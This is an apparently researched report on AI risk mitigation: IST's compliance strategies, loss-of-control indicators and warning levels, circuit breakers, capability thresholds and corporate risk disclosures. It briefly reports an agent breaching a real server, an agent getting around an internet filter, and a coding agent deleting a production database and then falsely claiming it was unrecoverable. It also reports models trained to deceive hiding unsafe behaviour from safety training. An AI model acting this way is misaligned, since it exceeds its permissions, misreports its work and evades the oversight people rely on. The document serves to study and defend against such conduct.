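The stages help with the second question because misuse that is hard to prevent at one stage may be easier to stop at another. Removing scam messages from the training data would do little to stop a gang from writing new ones, since a scam message looks much like an ordinary letter from a bank. The gang's behaviour is easier to recognise, because the gang might send thousands of similar requests in a day, each with a different customer's name.

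Tkeshelashvili and Saade include anomaly detection among the measures they take from Kangeter's report. Software monitors for unusual activity and alerts someone. The developer's response matters a great deal because most alerts can be false, even with an accurate detector. Suppose a service has a million accounts and 100 of them belong to scammers. A detector that flags 90% of scammers and 0.1% of honest users would flag 90 scammers and about 1,000 honest users. Suspending every flagged account would cut off about 11 honest users for each scammer. It would be better for the developer to have someone review the alerts, or to slow the flagged accounts down while it investigates.

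Anomaly detection works only while the model stays on the developer's servers. If scammers have downloaded a copy, someone else has to interrupt the scam later, such as a bank that delays unusual payments.

### IST's 39 strategies for compliance

In March 2025, Tkeshelashvili and Saade published 39 strategies for preventing compliance failures, 22 technical and 17 on policy. They developed the list with IST's working group, drawing on their earlier research and on existing rules and standards. Nineteen strategies belong to the first three stages and are for model builders, although two of these, a compliance team and a security programme, carry over to later stages. The other 20 are for both builders and deployers. Few organisations could adopt all 39, so Tkeshelashvili and Saade suggest choosing according to the use and the risk.

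Strategy 27, "human in the loop", asks an organisation to decide where an agent's independence is an advantage and where a person must stay involved. A pharmacy with an agent might divide its tasks like this:

| Task | What could go wrong | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the opening hours | A customer makes a wasted trip | Checks a sample each week |
| Reordering plasters | The shop has too many plasters | Can cancel the order before delivery |
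| Recommending a dose | A customer suffers a permanent injury | Approves each answer before the customer sees it |

IST classes this strategy as technical, but drawing up the table is mostly a policy decision. The pharmacy then needs software that enforces the table, so that the agent cannot recommend a dose without approval. Two other strategies support this one. Strategy 38 calls for rules on when and how to shut a system down and how to verify that it has stopped, and strategy 39 calls for a log of everything the system does. None of the three includes a test of whether the person notices mistakes, so the pharmacy would have to add one.

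Tkeshelashvili and Saade also make a business case for compliance, which matters because competition gives companies a reason to skip it. They note that four fines under the EU's data protection law totaled about €250 million in December 2024. They also cite a report by the consultancy Bain in which companies with an effective approach to responsible AI had twice the profit impact from their AI work as companies without one. The fines are a real incentive, but the Bain figure is weaker evidence because well-run companies may be better at both compliance and making money. The business case is weakest where the harm falls on people who are not customers.

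### Warning signs for loss of control

For loss of control, IST borrowed a method that US intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to spot an attack before it happened. Analysts first list **indicators**, which are developments to watch for, and then collect **indications**, which are evidence that those developments are occurring. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven indicators:

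- *Scheming*: a system secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate.
- *Manipulation*: it exploits vulnerable people or weak oversight.
- *Deception*: it gives people false beliefs.
- *Self-preserving behaviour*: it tries to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement.
- *Unauthorised resource acquisition*: it seeks access, tools or data beyond its limits.
- *Goal misgeneralisation*: it learns a goal that works in training and causes harm in new situations.
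- *Model and behaviour drift*: it gradually becomes less reliable or less safe.

They also define six warning levels, which in shortened form are:

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No warning signs |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same sign |
| 3 | Similar incidents in several settings, or two signs in one system |
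| 4 | Widespread incidents, three signs in one case, deliberate concealment or measurable harm |
| 5 | Control has broken down, corrections fail and harm is occurring on a large scale |

Unauthorised resource acquisition is one of the easier indicators to monitor, because it leaves traces such as unexpected network connections and unusual requests for permission. An alarm for these traces might have let OpenAI stop the Medicare breach as it happened, instead of discovering it almost two months later.

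The breach is harder to assign to a level. The agent was in training and evaluation, which suggests Level 1, but it got into a real server. The levels work best when tests stay inside the laboratory, which they did not do in several of the 2026 incidents.

The boundaries of Level 4 are also unclear. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues discuss a coding agent that deleted a company's production database in 2025, then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data. They link this case to deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming. An incident that people contained quickly would put the world at Level 4, the second-highest level, if any single condition is enough, but not if the level also requires widespread incidents. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, but a government that wanted to use the scale would first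 have to decide what Level 4 requires.

They want organisations to agree on responses before a crisis, but they do not assign a response to each level, and they leave mitigation strategies to later publications. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, goes further by matching responses to types of incident:

- If regaining control would be impossible, the only useful work happens beforehand, by limiting what an AI system could attack.
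- If regaining control would be extremely costly and the incident is accidental, automatic circuit breakers should respond.
- If regaining control would be extremely costly and the system is working against people, they should escalate their response in steps.

A circuit breaker cuts off a system's access when it crosses a preset limit. For example, a pharmacy could block any order ten times larger than usual until someone has looked at it. Circuit breakers suit accidents because they work without anyone having to diagnose the problem, and they act faster than a person could. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that at the highest levels people may have too little time between noticing a problem and containing it.

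People may not know at first which type of incident they are dealing with, as AISI's uncertainty about its own agents showed. Tripping the circuit breaker first seems sensible in either case. But if a system is resisting control, people should check from outside the system that it has stopped, rather than assume that the breaker worked.

### Stopping and supervising agents

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped write the Singapore Consensus, which followed a meeting in May 2026. Its companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles for managing their risks. Two of them, interruptibility and human oversight, apply directly to the third row of the pharmacy's table.

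Interruptibility and human oversight cover different failures. Interruptibility lets people stop an agent partway through its work, and human oversight puts someone in a position to know when to stop it. In a pharmacy, for example, a stop button might go unused because nobody is watching the agent, or a pharmacist might see a mistake and have no way to stop the agent.

Stopping an agent can also cause harm. If the pharmacy halts its agent after it has cancelled an old insulin order but before it has placed the new one, patients may go without insulin. The agent should therefore sequence its changes so that it can be interrupted safely, for example by confirming the new delivery before cancelling the old order. A good drill would stop the agent at several points and check the state of the orders each time.

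Several other principles make these two easier to apply. "Least privilege" limits an agent to the access its task needs, so there is less to interrupt. "Auditability" and "traceable identity" help people find out what happened and which agent did it.

The companion report draws on what leading developers reported about their own practices, so it is a good guide to what companies can already do, but developers have a reason to present their practices favourably. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that the principles vary in maturity, and that methods for systems of several agents are still at the research stage. They also warn that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so human operators may struggle to verify the oversight. A company that relies on AI oversight needs to test the overseer with planted errors.

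### When a threshold triggers a duty

Most of the measures described so far depend on someone deciding to use them. With a capability threshold, the developer makes that decision in advance by specifying a level of ability and the safeguards it will apply to any model that reaches that level. Ideally, it does this before it knows how burdensome those safeguards will be.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example. When the company gave the model a Critical rating for cybersecurity in September 2026, it limited access to the model's most powerful cyber functions. In terms of the five questions:

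| Question | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| How could harm occur? | An attacker uses the model to break into well-defended systems |
| Where can someone interrupt it? | Before the attacker gets access to those functions |
| Who can act? | OpenAI, which hosts the model |
| What is the measure? | Limited access to the most powerful cyber functions |
| What would show that it works? | Skilled testers without special access fail to get the same help |

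OpenAI's earlier pause, when it could not yet rule out that rating, was sensible because an unnecessary pause causes some delay, whereas a missed capability could lead to a serious attack.

Under California's SB 53, a threshold in a developer's published framework can become legally binding, although the developer still chooses where to set it.

Limiting access hinders defenders. A hospital's security team might want the same functions to find weaknesses in its own network before criminals do. If OpenAI approves such teams one by one, it has to judge who is trustworthy, and small organisations may struggle to qualify.

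A threshold is also only as reliable as the test used to check it, and the gap between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores shows how much a test can miss. Containment inside the company is needed as well, because limits on outside users don't protect anyone from the developer's own agents, such as those that attacked Hugging Face.

### What thresholds leave out

Capability thresholds depend on testing what a model can do, so they cannot cover races between AI developers. They also cannot cover whether a pharmacist reads what she approves, because that depends on the pharmacy. A model well below every threshold can still cause a customer to receive a dangerous dose.

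IST's 39 strategies fill some of these gaps, particularly for deployers, but none is aimed at competition between laboratories. The closest is strategy 34, which is for organisations to share safety information with governments, other companies and civil society. The omission is reasonable in a list written for individual organisations, since curbing a race between laboratories takes an agreement or a law.

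Open-weight models are another gap. Casper and Mindermann estimate that they are three to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the ability. If that holds, a developer that limits access to a dangerous function gives the world about a year at most before anyone can download something similar. The Singapore Consensus therefore gives more weight than its 2025 edition to "societal resilience", or preparing society for misuse and failures that nobody prevented. One measure is to screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that a supplier can refuse to make the parts for a dangerous virus even if a criminal has used a model to design it.

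Resilience is most valuable if defenders use the time well. If a hospital doesn't patch its systems during those months, it will have gained only a delay and will be no safer when the open version arrives.

### MIT's maps of mitigations and rules

An organisation looking for mitigations can start with the MIT AI Risk Initiative's mitigation database. A draft taxonomy sorts the entries into four broad types of control: governance, technical, operational, and transparency and accountability. For the pharmacy's chatbot, a governance control might give one manager the power to cancel the launch, and a technical control might block any dose above the legal maximum. An operational control could be a weekly review of wrong answers, and a transparency control could be a notice telling customers that they are talking to a machine.

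Considering every type of mitigation helps because people tend to think first of the kind they know best. An engineer may think of a filter and overlook the need for someone with the authority to switch the chatbot off.

The initiative also maps laws, standards and other governance documents to the risks they cover. The map records each document's jurisdiction, sector and legal status, and whom it applies to. A regulator could use it to look for risks that appear in many documents but in no binding law. Legal status matters as well as the number of documents, because ten voluntary guidelines that mention a risk may have less effect than one enforced law.

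A separate prototype, the AI Risk Navigator, connects the risks, incidents, mitigations and governance documents. In its guidance for AI tools that use this data, the initiative asks them to distinguish mitigation actions from evidence that the actions work. Human readers also need this distinction, because a measure's presence in the database shows only that someone has proposed it.

### What the largest companies report

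*Unmitigated?* used MIT's 24 risks to examine what large companies tell the public. The researchers took the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025 and drew another 100 at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They gave each randomly drawn company a weight of nine to estimate results for all 1,000.

They collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, and searched them for terms related to AI. They then had a language model label the passages that acknowledged a risk, and a person reviewed the evidence for each company. They also emailed the companies to ask for corrections. The emails reached 173 companies, and 16 replied.

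Of the largest 100 companies, 32% did not acknowledge any AI risk. The estimate for the largest 1,000 is 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%. The risks that companies acknowledged most often were mostly familiar business problems:

| Risk | Share of the largest 100 that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% |
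| Governance failure | 7% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% |
| AI misalignment | 2% |
| Competitive dynamics | 0% |

Companies were no more likely to acknowledge the risks that the Delphi experts had rated most severe. They were more likely to acknowledge risks to their own industry, but even companies in industries the experts considered extremely vulnerable to a risk failed to acknowledge it 77% of the time. Among the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment.

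The lack of disclosures about racing is easy to explain. A company that admitted to rushing unsafe products would invite lawsuits, and annual reports mainly warn investors about threats to the company itself. Most of the companies also use AI rather than compete to build the best model. The finding is good evidence that regulators can't use public reports to identify which companies are racing, though it provides little information about how many are.

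Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported at least one mitigation and only 68 acknowledged any of the 24 risks, so at least three reported a mitigation without acknowledging any of the risks. The researchers had planned to link each mitigation to a risk, but companies rarely gave enough detail.

The study has several limits:

- It measures what companies publish, not how well they manage their risks.
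- OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are missing because they were not listed on a stock market.
- Most of the documents date from 2025 or earlier, before the incidents of 2026.
- Labelling was partly a matter of judgement. When people independently coded whether a passage acknowledged a risk, their kappa ranged from 0.43 to 0.72.

The researchers propose that every large company should report on a small common set of risks, plus others that depend on its industry and its role in AI. A bank might report on cyberattacks because it is large, on fraud because it is a bank, and on risks from interacting agents because it uses them. Companies would also have to say which mitigation addresses which risk.

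Existing frameworks come close to this. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires an organisation to list every control and justify including or excluding it. The voluntary Hiroshima reporting framework, which the G7 started, includes detailed questions about risk management, but a company could complete it without naming any risk it faces.

Climate reporting offers some evidence that disclosure rules can change behaviour. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to similar European firms. But emissions are easier to measure than most AI risks, so a company could satisfy an AI reporting rule by rewording its reports without improving its safeguards.

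### When a listed measure does not work

The main objection to all these catalogues is that listing a measure does not make it effective. Gipiškis and colleagues' 2024 catalogue includes restricting a model's access to the web during training. OpenAI had an internet filter in place in September 2026, and a reviewer could have marked this measure as implemented the day before an agent got around the filter.

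A mitigation can even make a problem harder to see. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe experiments in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave deceptively and then gave them safety training. The models still behaved deceptively afterwards, and in some cases they became better at recognising tests and hiding their unsafe behaviour. A developer who looked only at the test results would have believed that the training had worked.

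Gipiškis and colleagues deal with part of this problem by marking some measures as experimental, which warns readers that researchers do not yet know their drawbacks well. Even a mature measure can fail in a new setting, so an organisation should also record how much it knows about each measure in its own case:

1. Someone has written the measure down.
2. People are using it.
3. It has passed a realistic test.
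4. Harm has fallen since its introduction, and other explanations are unlikely.

Most of what companies publish reaches only the first or second step. The fourth is often impossible for rare catastrophes, because a year without one proves very little. The third is then the best available evidence, and its strength depends on the size of the test. A pharmacist who catches all ten planted errors has given an encouraging result, but someone who misses a quarter of all errors would still get a perfect score about 6% of the time. With 100 planted errors, a perfect score would be about as unlikely (5%) for someone who misses only 3%.

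Organisations need not wait for proof before adopting a promising measure. Casper and Mindermann observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and argue that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Tkeshelashvili and Saade accept that no combination of strategies removes all risk. An organisation should lower its rating of a risk only after the measure has passed a test, and should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or gives it new tools.
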